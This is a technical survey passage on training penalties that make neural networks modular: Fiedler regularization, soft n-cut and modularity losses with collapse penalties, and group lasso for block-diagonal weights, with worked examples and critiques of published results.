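No later paper appears to have repeated the experiment or trained a network with this penalty. Sun and Guyon's 2023 survey describes how the work measures clusters but leaves out the penalty. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) produces clusters with a different penalty, derived from noise in neurons. It uses Laplacian eigenvalues after training to count the clusters, by finding the largest gap between successive eigenvalues. The most similar method is Fiedler regularization, which *Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks* (2023) develops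 from the second eigenvalue of the unnormalized Laplacian.

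## Fiedler regularization, which penalizes connectivity

A year before Filan and colleagues published their penalty, Tam and Dunson, in *Fiedler Regularization* (2020), had already added a Laplacian eigenvalue to the training loss of a neural network. They wanted networks that make fewer mistakes on new data, and had no interest in clusters for their own sake. Fully connected layers contain many redundant paths, which let hidden neurons become dependent on each other. This co-adaptation contributes to overfitting, where a network does well on its training data and worse on anything else. Dropout is one way to counteract it. Tam and Dunson instead penalize how firmly the whole weight graph holds together:

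$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \delta\, \lambda_2(L), \qquad L = D - A,$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their extended paper, *Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks*, keeps the method and the experiments and adds more theory.

### What the Fiedler value measures

The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the unnormalized Laplacian $L$, which mathematicians also call the algebraic connectivity. Give every neuron $i$ a number $u_i$, such that the numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. The Fiedler value is the smallest possible value of a sum over the edges:

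$$\lambda_2 = \min_u \sum_{(i,j)} |w_{ij}|\,(u_i - u_j)^2 .$$

The numbers that achieve the minimum form the Fiedler vector. Like its normalized counterpart, the Fiedler value is 0 if the graph is disconnected and small if only weak edges connect its parts.

For the 2×2 matrix with $a$ on the diagonal and a smaller $b$ off it, the Fiedler value is $2b$, while the second eigenvalue of $L_{\text{norm}}$ is $2b/(a+b)$. The two are equal at $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ because every neuron then has degree 1. Increasing $a$ lowers the normalized eigenvalue but doesn't change the Fiedler value. Halving all the weights halves the Fiedler value, even though the same share of edge weight still crosses between the clusters. According to von Luxburg, normalized spectral clustering optimizes for both weak connections between clusters and strong connections within them, while the unnormalized version optimizes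 only for the first.

Unequal degrees make a bigger difference. Suppose the 2×2 example has a third input, $x_3$, with a weight of 0.05 to each output. Its degree is 0.1, about a tenth of any other neuron's. The second eigenvalue of $L_{\text{norm}}$ is 0.219, and its eigenvector still separates $x_1$ and $y_1$ from $x_2$ and $y_2$. But the Fiedler value is 0.123, and the Fiedler vector separates $x_3$ from the other four neurons. Removing the two weights of $x_3$ would therefore reduce the Fiedler value to 0 while leaving the two clusters as connected as before.

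This can happen in any network, because the Fiedler value of a graph with $n$ nodes never exceeds $n/(n-1)$ times the smallest degree, so one weakly connected neuron is enough to make it small. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes the same weakness in clustering algorithms. The choice of Laplacian hardly matters when degrees are similar, but it considerably affects the results when they vary widely, and clustering with the unnormalized Laplacian sometimes produces clusters of a single node.

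### A weighted L1 penalty as a substitute

To avoid recomputing the Fiedler vector after every training step, Tam and Dunson hold a vector $u$ fixed for a while and use the sum itself as the penalty:

$$\lambda_2 \;\le\; \sum_{(i,j)} |w_{ij}|\,(u_i - u_j)^2 .$$

The inequality holds for every $u$ of length 1 whose entries add up to 0, since $\lambda_2$ is the minimum over all such vectors. When $u$ is the current Fiedler vector, the two sides are equal. The substitute is an L1 penalty that gives the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ its own strength, $(u_i - u_j)^2$, which is large when the two neurons' entries in $u$ are far apart.

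In the 2×2 example, the Fiedler vector gives ½ to $x_1$ and $y_1$ and −½ to $x_2$ and $y_2$. The strength is 0 for the two weights inside the clusters and 1 for the two crossing weights, so the penalty is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which equals $\lambda_2$. Each step of gradient descent on the penalty shrinks both crossing weights by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. A vector that grouped $x_1$ with $y_2$ instead would give a penalty of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. This is still an upper bound on $\lambda_2$, but descent would shrink the strong weights, so the substitute is only useful while $u$ is reasonably up to date.

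The extended paper also gives $-u_i u_j$ as the derivative of $\lambda_2$ with respect to the size of a weight, which leaves out the weight's effect on the degrees. For weights inside the clusters, this formula gives −¼, but the derivative should be zero because $\lambda_2 = 2b$ does not depend on them. *The folded concave Laplacian spectral penalty learns block diagonal sparsity patterns* (Carmichael, 2021) gives the correct derivative, the squared difference $(u_i - u_j)^2$. The mistake does not affect training with the substitute, whose gradient has the right form.

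Tam and Dunson start with the exact Fiedler vector of the initial weights and suggest recomputing it about once every 100 steps. Their MNIST networks train for 6,000 steps, so this schedule would need about 60 recomputations instead of 6,000. Between recomputations, computing the penalty takes time proportional to the number of weights, whereas a full eigenvalue computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. A network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 500 neurons and 10 outputs has about 1.1 million weights and 2,794 nodes, and the cube of 2,794 is about 22 billion. Tam and Dunson report that training was only slightly slower than with L1 or dropout.

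They cite Weyl's inequality to justify the infrequent updates. If training changes the Laplacian by a matrix $H$, no eigenvalue moves by more than the norm of $H$, so the substitute exceeds the true Fiedler value by at most twice that norm. But when $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are nearly equal, even a small $H$ can change the Fiedler vector a lot, so an old vector may give nearly the right penalty but shrink the wrong weights.

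### Early layers against late layers

In a layered network, the weakest division is often one between early and late layers. Take a network with $m$ layers of $h$ neurons each, counting inputs and outputs, in which every weight has size $w$. One can give all neurons in a layer the same number and let the numbers change gradually from the input to the output. The best such choice gives the sum a value of

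$$2hw\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi}{m}\right),$$

which is about $0.38\,hw$ for five layers. Every eigenvector that distinguishes neurons within the same layer has an eigenvalue of at least $hw$. With more than three layers, the Fiedler vector therefore orders the neurons by depth.

A network with random initial weights is similar, because each neuron has hundreds of weights and their differences mostly average out. At the start of training, the substitute penalizes all weights between two adjacent layers about equally, and penalizes weights in the middle of the network more than those at its ends. It does not encourage clusters that run side by side from input to output. Removing the weights it penalizes most would stop information from reaching the output, so the task loss counteracts the penalty. Penalizing the second eigenvalue of $L_{\text{norm}}$ has the same tendency, but Filan and colleagues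 penalize the third and fourth as well. As training makes the weights less even, the Fiedler vector may divide the network differently. Tam and Dunson do not report which neurons it separated in their networks.

### Accuracy on three datasets

They compared the penalty with three standard methods: dropout, L1 regularization and weight decay, which shrinks large weights more than small ones. All networks were five-layer perceptrons. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the hidden layers had 500 neurons and training lasted ten epochs. The third dataset, from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), contains the activity levels of 20,531 genes in 800 patients with five types of tumour. For TCGA, the hidden layers had 50 neurons, and the networks trained on 600 patients for five epochs. The table shows median percentage accuracies over five runs, with standard deviations for the test results.

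| Method | MNIST, training | MNIST, test | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | TCGA, training | TCGA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 90.32 | 90.25 ± 0.35 | 28.52 | 28.88 ± 1.11 | 91.5 | 94.53 ± 12.46 |
| Weight decay | 95.12 | 94.98 ± 0.07 | 52.93 | 50.55 ± 0.39 | 57 | 60.2 ± 20.94 |
| Dropout | 94.52 | 94.5 ± 0.18 | 46.61 | 44.63 ± 0.39 | 25.33 | 23.88 ± 7.36 |
| Fiedler | 96.54 | 96.1 ± 0.12 | 57.99 | 52.26 ± 0.27 | 93.33 | 90.55 ± 20.73 |

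Fiedler regularization had the highest test accuracy on both image datasets. L1 did best on the tumour data, but the results varied so much between runs that its four-point lead means little.

The evidence that the penalty improved generalization is weak. The tables include no network trained without regularization, so the penalty may have helped or only done less harm than the other methods. On MNIST, each of the four methods had nearly the same accuracy in training as in testing, which left hardly any overfitting to reduce. On CIFAR-10, the Fiedler networks had the largest gap between training and test accuracy, at 5.7 points, compared with 2.4 for weight decay and 2.0 for dropout. They did better on new images because they fitted the training images better, as one would expect from weak regularization and a short training run.

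The chosen settings support this reading. After a rough search on a small validation set, Tam and Dunson chose a strength of 0.001 for L1 and 0.01 for the Fiedler penalty. These numbers are not comparable, because the Fiedler penalty also multiplies each weight by $(u_i - u_j)^2$. Over all pairs of $n$ neurons, these squared differences add up to exactly $n$. In the MNIST network with four hidden layers, they therefore average at most 2,794 / 1,147,000, or about 0.0024, per weight. If the code follows the printed formulas, the L1 penalty on an average weight was at least 40 times as strong as the Fiedler penalty. Filan and colleagues used an L1 strength of 0.00005 on MNIST, a twentieth of Tam and Dunson's, and their perceptrons reached about 98 per cent test accuracy. They also trained for longer and with a different optimizer, but an excessive penalty probably explains much of the poor L1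 performance in the table.

The extended paper gives an upper bound on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The proof assumes a fixed $u$, whereas training recomputes $u$ from the weights. It also turns the weighted penalty into a limit on the ordinary L1 size of the weights, by dividing by the smallest strength in each layer. Limiting the L1 size directly would give a bound at least as tight, so the result is no reason to prefer the Fiedler weighting either.

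### How connectivity changed during training

Tam and Dunson tracked the Fiedler value while the networks trained, but they describe the results only in words. The value tended to rise without regularization and fell very gradually with the Fiedler penalty. With L1, it could fall very quickly, and the network often became disconnected early in training. They attribute this to L1 penalizing all weights equally, which makes its strength hard to choose. A weak penalty takes too long to produce zeros, and a strong one removes necessary weights.

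A network can become disconnected without splitting into two working parts. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST pictures are black in every training image. If the data represent black as 0, the task loss never changes the weights of these pixels, and L1 shrinks the weights until the pixels are disconnected. The Fiedler value is then 0, however connected the rest of the network is. Filan and colleagues saw something similar with L2 regularization, which also penalizes the size of weights. Some of their networks had n-cuts near 0 because small groups of neurons had almost detached from the rest, and the researchers retrained those networks. The gradual changes in the Fiedler value are also ambiguous, because it rises and falls with the overall size of the weights. An n-cut, or the second eigenvalue of $L_{\text{norm}}$, would have distinguished a change in size from a change in structure.

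If the Fiedler penalty disconnects the graph, Tam and Dunson suggest dropping the smaller piece from the Laplacian and continuing with the rest. This seems to have been a minor concern, because they found that actual sparsity often required a stronger penalty or longer training. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, since ordinary gradient descent tends to push a small weight back and forth across 0 without stopping there. They propose methods that set small weights to exactly 0.

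Neither paper divides the trained networks into clusters, counts the clusters or tests what any group of neurons does. By a Cheeger inequality, a low Fiedler value guarantees that some set of at most half the neurons has little edge weight, per neuron in the set, connecting it to the rest of the network. That set could be a single pixel or the first few layers, and the experiments provide no evidence that it was ever a module.

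### Later uses of the idea

Carmichael's work connects the Fiedler penalty to the search for clusters. The eigenvalues of $L$ add up to the sum of the degrees, which is twice the total absolute weight. In the 2×2 example, the eigenvalues add up to 0 + 0.2 + 1.8 + 2 = 4, and the weights add up to 2. Penalizing all eigenvalues equally is therefore the same as L1, whereas the Fiedler penalty uses only one eigenvalue. Carmichael's own penalty applies a function that rises steeply near 0 and can level off for larger values, so it mainly penalizes small eigenvalues. Once the graph has $K$ separate pieces and the next eigenvalue is large enough, the penalty acts only on edges between pieces, which makes it suitable for finding several blocks at once. Carmichael tested it on statistical models such as regression and covariance estimation. Tam and Dunson consider the algorithm too computationally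 demanding for deep networks.

Researchers who want interpretable networks appear not to have adopted the Fiedler penalty. Filan and colleagues do not cite it. Soligo and colleagues assign neurons positions in space and penalize the length of the connections between them. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha and colleagues, 2024) uses an "enmeshment loss" that discourages interaction between clusters. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) uses a Laplacian to find interpretable features in language models, but its penalty makes each feature vary smoothly over a graph of neurons rather than breaking the graph apart. It uses the normalized Laplacian because a few neurons with very high degrees could otherwise dominate the penalty. *Graph Learning with Spectral Connectivity Priors for Scarce Data* (2026) uses the second eigenvalue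 for the opposite purpose, in a penalty that keeps graphs learned from small datasets well connected.

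## Losses that learn soft cluster assignments

The eigenvalue penalties never assign a neuron to a cluster, so researchers have to find the clusters after training. Another family of losses learns the assignment by gradient descent. A neuron that must be either inside or outside a cluster cannot move by a small step, so these losses give each neuron $i$ a vector $s_i$ of $k$ memberships, which are positive and add up to 1. A neuron might belong 70 per cent to one cluster and 30 per cent to another. The softmax function computes the memberships from $k$ unrestricted numbers:

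$$s_{ic} = \frac{e^{z_{ic}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} e^{z_{il}}} .$$

Training adjusts the $z$ values, and at the end each neuron joins the cluster in which it has the largest membership.

Researchers built these losses for data graphs with fixed edges, such as citation networks. The $z$ values usually come from a graph neural network, which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. The same formulas apply to a weight graph, but its edges also change during training.

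### Soft n-cut and soft modularity

Suppose each neuron picked a cluster at random, with its memberships as the probabilities. One can then work out the expected cut and the expected volume of every cluster. Nazi, Hang and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Clustering by Learning to Optimize Expected Normalized Cuts*, divide one by the other:

$$\text{soft n-cut} = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, s_{ic}\,(1 - s_{jc})}{\sum_i d_i\, s_{ic}} .$$

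The method is called CNC. What it calls the "expected normalized cut" is a ratio of expected values, which generally differs from the expected value of the ratio.

There is another way to soften the n-cut. Let $S$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $s_i$, and $S_c$ its column for cluster $c$. If memberships are 0 or 1, squaring them changes nothing, so $S_c^{\top} D S_c$ is also the volume of cluster $c$. This gives

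$$\text{soft n-cut} = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \left( 1 - \frac{S_c^{\top} A\, S_c}{S_c^{\top} D\, S_c} \right).$$

Duval and Malliaros (2022), in *Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks*, use this form, up to a constant and a scale factor, along with a version that counts triangles instead of edges. This form and CNC both equal the ordinary n-cut when every membership is 0 or 1. They differ for fractional memberships because this form squares the memberships in the denominator and CNC does not. MinCutPool, from *Spectral Clustering with Graph Neural Networks for Graph Pooling* (Bianchi, Grattarola and Alippi, 2019), sums the numerators and the denominators over all clusters before dividing.

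Modularity softens more easily. With $B_{ij} = A_{ij} - d_i d_j / 2m$,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \mathrm{Tr}(S^{\top} B S) = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\; s_i \cdot s_j .$$

The sum on the right shows that training makes the memberships of two nodes more alike if $B_{ij}$ is positive and less alike if it is negative, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Modularity Maximization for Graph Clustering*. In the 2×2 example from the first section, $B$ is 0.65 for $x_1$ and $y_1$, −0.15 for $x_1$ and $y_2$, and −0.25 for $x_1$ and $x_2$. Training always pushes the memberships of two neurons in the same layer of a perceptron apart, since they cannot have an edge.

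### Gradients for memberships and weights

For soft modularity, the derivative with respect to a neuron's memberships is

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_j B_{ij}\, s_j ,$$

and the chain rule carries it on to the $z$ values. The softmax multiplies each derivative by $s_{ic}$, so a membership close to 0 hardly changes. A neuron that commits to a cluster early therefore tends to stay there.

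On a data graph, this is the only route for the gradient. On a weight graph, the edge strengths $A_{ij}$ are the absolute values of weights, so they receive a gradient too. Let $V_c$ be the expected volume of cluster $c$, and $r_c = S_c^{\top} A S_c / V_c$ the share of its edge weight that stays inside. For the soft n-cut of CNC,

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{soft n-cut}}{\partial A_{ij}} = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \frac{r_c\,(s_{ic} + s_{jc}) - 2\, s_{ic}\, s_{jc}}{V_c} .$$

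If two neurons share a cluster, the product $s_{ic}\, s_{jc}$ is large and gradient descent strengthens their edge. Otherwise the first term dominates and the edge shrinks. With the natural division of the 2×2 example, the two edges inside clusters have a combined derivative of −0.2, and the two edges between clusters have a combined derivative of 1.8. The eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ gave the same values.

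The main advantage of learning soft assignments over computing eigenvalues is speed. Bianchi and colleagues estimate that their loss takes about $k(E + nk)$ operations for $n$ nodes, $E$ edges and $k$ clusters. For the perceptron with 1,818 neurons, about 400,000 weights and 12 clusters, that is roughly 5 million operations per step. A full eigenvalue computation scales with the cube of the number of neurons, which is about 6 billion here.

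### Why the memberships collapse

Since $L = D - A$, each term of the second soft n-cut equals $S_c^{\top} L S_c / S_c^{\top} D S_c$. The identity for the Laplacian turns the numerator into

$$S_c^{\top} L S_c = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(s_{ic} - s_{jc})^2 ,$$

which is zero whenever all neurons have the same membership in cluster $c$. If every membership is $1/k$, the soft n-cut is therefore exactly zero, the lowest value it can have, on any graph whatsoever. Spectral clustering avoids this by requiring its $k$ eigenvectors to be at right angles, which rules out $k$ identical columns, but softmax memberships have no such restriction.

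In CNC's version, setting every membership to $1/k$ gives each cluster an expected cut of $(1/k)(1 - 1/k) \cdot 2m$ and an expected volume of $2m/k$. Each cluster contributes their ratio, $1 - 1/k$, so the total is $k - 1$, the same as for a graph with no clusters. Putting every neuron in one cluster is no better, because each of the other, nearly empty clusters contributes about 1.

The 2×2 example covers the full range between the extremes. In the table, $x_1$ and $y_1$ have membership $p$ in the first cluster and $1-p$ in the second, and $x_2$ and $y_2$ have the reverse.

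| $p$ | Soft n-cut, plain denominator | Soft n-cut, squared denominator | Soft Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.488 | 0.156 | 0.256 |
| 0.7 | 0.872 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Lowering the soft n-cut with the plain denominator, or raising $Q$, sharpens the memberships, but lowering the version with the squared denominator blurs them, even though this graph has two obvious clusters.

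Soft modularity $Q$ is zero both when all memberships are equal and when one cluster contains everything. Training can escape, but it may be slow to start, because the rows of $B$ add up to zero and $Q$ therefore has no gradient when all neurons have the same memberships. In the 2×2 example, moving $x_2$ alone out of the single cluster lowers $Q$, while moving $x_2$ and $y_2$ together raises it. Two papers take more extreme positions. *Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues, 2020) describes the single cluster as a local optimum that traps gradient descent, while *Bounded Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Neocosmos, Baptista and Ludwig, 2025) treats it as harmless because a good division has a positive $Q$.

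### Penalties against collapse

CNC has no penalty against collapse. It uses a variant of softmax with added noise and a falling temperature, which pushes memberships towards 0 or 1. Nazi and colleagues tested it on graphs that link similar images. On CIFAR-10 test images, CNC's ten clusters had an n-cut of 2.451, against 4.229 for SpectralNet, an earlier method that learns eigenvectors and then applies k-means. CNC's clusters also matched the true classes for 70 per cent of the images, compared with 49 per cent for SpectralNet.

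The same researchers add a balance penalty in *GAP* (2019), which divides graphs into parts of equal size. If $n_c = \sum_i s_{ic}$ is the expected number of nodes in part $c$, the penalty is $\sum_c (n_c - n/k)^2$. *VLSI Hypergraph Partitioning with Deep Learning* (2024) argues that this term is not scaled to the n-cut, so training mainly optimizes balance. Even a slight imbalance can indeed outweigh the n-cut. Splitting 1,000 nodes into 510 and 490 gives a penalty of 200, while the n-cut of two clusters cannot exceed 2. GAP still did well in its own tests, dividing the computation graph of VGG into three almost equal parts and cutting 4 per cent of the edges, compared with 5 per cent for hMETIS, a widely used partitioning program.

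MinCutPool needs a stronger remedy, because its cut term is lowest when the memberships collapse. Bianchi and colleagues add an orthogonality penalty,

$$\left\| \frac{S^{\top} S}{\| S^{\top} S \|_F} - \frac{I}{\sqrt{k}} \right\|_F ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is zero only if the columns of $S$ are at right angles and equally long, as they are for hard clusters of equal size. In the 2×2 example, the natural division has a total loss of −0.9, and equal memberships have −1 + 0.765 = −0.235, so the penalty reverses the preference.

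On Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers, MinCutPool's clusters scored 0.404 for agreement with the papers' topics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spectral clustering scored 0.025, but it didn't use the words in the papers as MinCutPool did, so the comparison is weak evidence of the loss's effect.

Tsitsulin and colleagues found that the orthogonality penalty dominated training on Cora, and the cut term ended up worse than for a random assignment. Bianchi and colleagues had also seen the cut term stay above its minimum, and considered this a good compromise between the two terms. Tsitsulin and colleagues propose DMoN, which maximizes soft modularity and adds a milder collapse penalty:

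$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{n} \left\| \sum_i s_i \right\| - 1 .$$

With 16 clusters on Cora, an average of 12.2 per cent of a cluster's edges left it under DMoN, compared with 23.3 per cent under MinCutPool. $Q$ was 0.765 for DMoN and 0.703 for MinCutPool. DMoN changes both the score and the penalty, so it is unclear from these results which change helped.

The three penalties treat the two kinds of collapse differently:

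| Penalty | Equal hard clusters | Everything in one cluster | All memberships $1/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP, balance | 0 | $n^2(1 - 1/k)$ | 0 |
| MinCutPool, orthogonality | 0 | $\sqrt{2 - 2/\sqrt{k}}$ | $\sqrt{2 - 2/\sqrt{k}}$ |
| DMoN, collapse | 0 | $\sqrt{k} - 1$ | 0 |

Neocosmos and colleagues point out the zero in the last column for DMoN. A zero there is not a problem for GAP or DMoN because their main terms already favour sharp memberships. If the denominator were squared, equal memberships would still be a perfect solution under either penalty.

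None of these penalties guarantees that all $k$ clusters get used, since a cluster may not be the largest membership of any node. Neocosmos and colleagues therefore add a term that penalizes using fewer than $l$ clusters. They divide each node's memberships by its largest one, take the highest resulting value in each cluster, and subtract the sum of the $l$ highest values from $l$. A cluster's value is 1 if at least one node would join it. Equal memberships also satisfy this term, but a separate balance term discourages them. On small artificial graphs, all runs but one met the minimum. The exception required seven clusters from a graph built with five, and a much larger weight on the term fixed it. *Deep Modularity Networks with Diversity-Preserving Regularization* (2025) takes a gentler approach, extending DMoN with an entropy term that keeps memberships uncertain for longer so that training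 does not abandon clusters early.

### When the graph is the network in training

None of these papers trains a classifier or a language model on the soft n-cut or soft modularity of its own weights. GAP comes closest in subject, but the nodes of its VGG graph are operations such as convolutions, and the graph stays fixed. The formulas still indicate what would change if the loss were

$$\text{task loss}(W) + \alpha \cdot \text{soft n-cut}(S, |W|) .$$

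Collapse would do more damage in a network than on a data graph, where it spoils the clustering but leaves the graph unchanged. In a network, it would also remove the penalty's pressure on the weights, because when memberships are equal, neither version of the soft n-cut nor soft modularity depends on the weights. With a squared denominator, the penalty would have the value that indicates perfect separation even though the network had not changed.

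There would also be little structure to discover at first, because an untrained perceptron, unlike a citation network, has almost no separate communities. Early memberships would fit chance patterns in the random weights. The gradient would then turn these arbitrary groups into real clusters by shrinking the weights between them.

As with the Fiedler value, the easiest division to learn might be one between early and late layers. In a network with six layers of neurons and the same total weight between each adjacent pair, splitting after the third layer cuts one of the five sets of connections and gives an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Two clusters that run side by side through the same untrained network have an n-cut of about 1. The memberships could therefore reach a low score without any change to the weights, and the balance penalties would not discourage this split because both halves are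 the same size. Applying a balance penalty to each layer separately would prevent it.

### Fixed assignments and prescribed wiring

Fixing the memberships before training avoids all these problems. Golechha and colleagues do this by assigning consecutive blocks of neurons to clusters. The soft n-cut then becomes the ordinary n-cut, and only changes to the weights can lower it. If every cluster has neurons in every layer, the clusters also can't divide the network by depth.

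A partition chosen before training is arbitrary, though this matters little for hidden neurons. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so before training it makes no difference which of the layer's neurons go in which cluster. The number and sizes of the clusters matter more, as does the assignment of inputs and outputs, which have fixed meanings. Suppose a task requires strong weights from $x_1$ to $y_2$ and from $x_2$ to $y_1$. If the partition puts $x_1$ with $y_1$, the n-cut is 1.8 and the penalty discourages the weights the task needs. Learned memberships could regroup the neurons and reduce the n-cut to 0.2. The assignment of hidden neurons also matters in a network that is already trained, because they are no longer interchangeable. SplitNet, an image classifier that a later section describes, learns its assignments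 together with its weights, using a different penalty.

A more drastic option is to fix the wiring before training, leaving out most connections between clusters. Arya and Lee (2025), in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance of neural networks*, built five-layer perceptrons this way and trained them on CIFAR-10. They generated sparse graphs of 128 nodes in up to eight communities and repeated the same wiring between successive hidden layers, but kept the input and output layers fully connected. A mixing parameter $\mu$ set the share of each node's edges that led to other communities. For $c$ equal communities, the modularity $Q$ is about $1 - \mu - 1/c$.

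The best network improved by 5.3 per cent on a fully connected one, which misclassified 33.28 per cent of images. Arya and Lee credit the communities, but their measurements fit sparsity better as an explanation. Sparse random graphs without communities also beat the fully connected network. When they varied $\mu$ and kept the expected number of edges constant, errors fell as more connections ran between communities, and the best results came where $Q$ was near zero or negative. With eight layers, every network with communities that they tested did worse than the fully connected one.

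## Group lasso and block-diagonal weight matrices

Wiring that researchers fix before training has exact zeros between clusters. A penalty usually leaves small weights there, and many small weights can add up. The group lasso is a penalty that can reach exact zeros during training. It divides the weights into groups, often rectangular blocks of a weight matrix, and adds the length of each group to the loss:

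$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_g \| w^{(g)} \| ,$$

where $\|w^{(g)}\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in group $g$. Statisticians introduced it for problems in which, as Carmichael puts it, predefined groups of variables should enter or leave a model together.

### Why the norm must not be squared

The gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ is $w$, so the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the block and never brings it exactly to zero. The gradient of $\|w\|$ is $w/\|w\|$, which has length 1 however small the block is. With a penalty of $\lambda\|w\|$, the block therefore reaches zero and stays there if the task loss's gradient with respect to the block has norm less than $\lambda$.

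One can write this as a shrinkage step that follows each ordinary training step. Let $v$ be the block after the training step and $t$ the learning rate times $\lambda$. The shrinkage step replaces $v$ with the block $w$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w - v\|^2 + t\,\|w\| .$$

The best $w$ points in the same direction as $v$, so only its length $r$ remains to be found. Minimizing $\frac{1}{2}(r - \|v\|)^2 + t r$ gives $r = \|v\| - t$, or zero if that is negative. Therefore

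$$w = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{t}{\|v\|}\right) v .$$

With a squared penalty, $\frac{t}{2}\|w\|^2$, the answer is $w = v/(1+t)$ instead. For $t = 0.1$, the two rules give:

| Norm before the step | After the group lasso step | After the squared penalty step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 (scaled by two thirds) | 0.273 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.073 |

If the task loss did not counteract the penalty, three group lasso steps would reduce the larger block to zero, while ten steps of the squared penalty would leave it with a norm of 0.116. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2019) likewise write in *Exploring Structural Sparsity of Deep Networks via Inverse Scale Spaces* that squared penalties do not explicitly enforce sparsity, whereas other researchers have used the group lasso to find sparse structures in deep networks.

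The group lasso does not set individual weights to zero inside a block it keeps. For example, a block with weights of 0.29 and 0.08 has a norm of about 0.3, so a threshold of 0.1 shrinks both weights by a third. An L1 penalty with the same threshold acts on each weight separately and would set the 0.08 weight to zero.

### Block-sparse speech recognizers

In *Block-Sparse Recurrent Neural Networks*, Narang, Undersander and Diamos (2017) used the group lasso to reduce the memory and computation that speech recognition needs. Recurrent networks process a recording step by step and feed their hidden neurons' outputs back in at the next step. The main network had 67 million weights, with 1,760 hidden neurons in each of seven bidirectional recurrent layers, and trained on 2,100 hours of English speech. Scattered zeros save less memory because the computer must store the position of every remaining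 weight, and for 16-bit weights these positions take up twice as much memory as the weights. Storing the positions of 4×4 blocks instead adds only 12.5 per cent to the memory the weights need.

They compared the group lasso with block pruning, which sets a whole block to zero if its largest weight is below a threshold. The threshold rises until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and pruned blocks stay at zero. In a third method, the group lasso shrinks unimportant blocks while pruning removes them, and both stop at the same time. The table shows the results for 4×4 blocks. The error rate is the percentage of characters the network got wrong.

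| Hidden neurons per layer | Method | Weights (millions) | Share of zeros | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,760 | None | 67 | 0% | 15.36 |
| 704 | None | 11.6 | 0% | 18.95 |
| 1,760 | Block pruning | 7.3 | 89.2% | 17.93 |
| 1,760 | Group lasso | 10.9 | 83.3% | 30.14 |
| 1,760 | Both | 6.2 | 90.8% | 19.24 |
| 2,560 | Group lasso | 24.4 | 82.8% | 27.40 |
| 2,560 | Both | 12.9 | 90.8% | 15.89 |

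The group lasso alone nearly doubled the error rate. It needed a $\lambda$ about three times as large as in the combined method to produce enough zeros, and the larger $\lambda$ also shrank the blocks that the network needed. Narang and colleagues found that the networks fitted even their training data poorly. The shrinkage formula explains why, since it subtracts $t$ from the norm of every surviving block at every step.

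It is unclear whether the group lasso adds anything to pruning. With 1,760 neurons, pruning alone had the lower error rate, but it also left more weights. The group lasso gave a good result with 2,560 neurons, but there is no result for pruning alone at that size to compare it with.

With larger blocks, fewer weights could be set to zero before the error rate rose sharply. In shorter runs, the error rate rose by 30 per cent or more once the share of zeros passed 95 per cent for individual weights, 90 per cent for 4×4 blocks and 86 per cent for 16×16 blocks. A large block is more likely to contain at least one weight that matters.

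Later work on language models found large blocks less harmful. *BLaST* (2025) prunes blocks in the feed-forward layers of transformers during training, reaching up to 70 per cent zeros. For GPT2-large, it reports test perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 5.02 without pruning and 6.43 when individual weights were pruned. Pruning blocks from 16×16 to 128×128 gave between 5.42 and 5.49, with no trend by size. The method keeps some layers near the output dense to protect accuracy, which fits the finding by Narang and colleagues that sparsity does more harm there.

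### Why scattered blocks do not separate a network

A block-sparse matrix can be almost entirely zeros and still connect all its inputs and outputs in a single graph. With 4×4 blocks, a 1,760×1,760 matrix has 193,600 blocks, each joining one of 440 groups of inputs to one of 440 groups of outputs. Linking all 880 groups takes only 879 well-placed nonzero blocks, so the other 99.5 per cent could be zero.

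Such a matrix would keep about 21,000 blocks, or 48 for each group of inputs, at the sparsity that Narang and colleagues reached by pruning. If these blocks were in random positions, the graph would almost certainly be connected, and groups would start to disconnect from it only above roughly 98.6 per cent sparsity. Pruning does not choose positions at random, so this is only a guide. But in a network with 89 per cent zeros, only 180 of 38,270 neurons had lost all their outgoing weights.

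For separation, the penalty has to apply only to the blocks that join different clusters. Suppose the neurons on both sides of a matrix belong to $k$ clusters, and $W_{ab}$ is the block of weights from cluster $a$ to cluster $b$. The penalty is then

$$\lambda \sum_{a \neq b} \| W_{ab} \| .$$

If the group lasso penalty drives every off-diagonal block to zero, the weight matrix is block-diagonal. The penalty doesn't apply to the diagonal blocks, so they can keep whatever weights the task needs.

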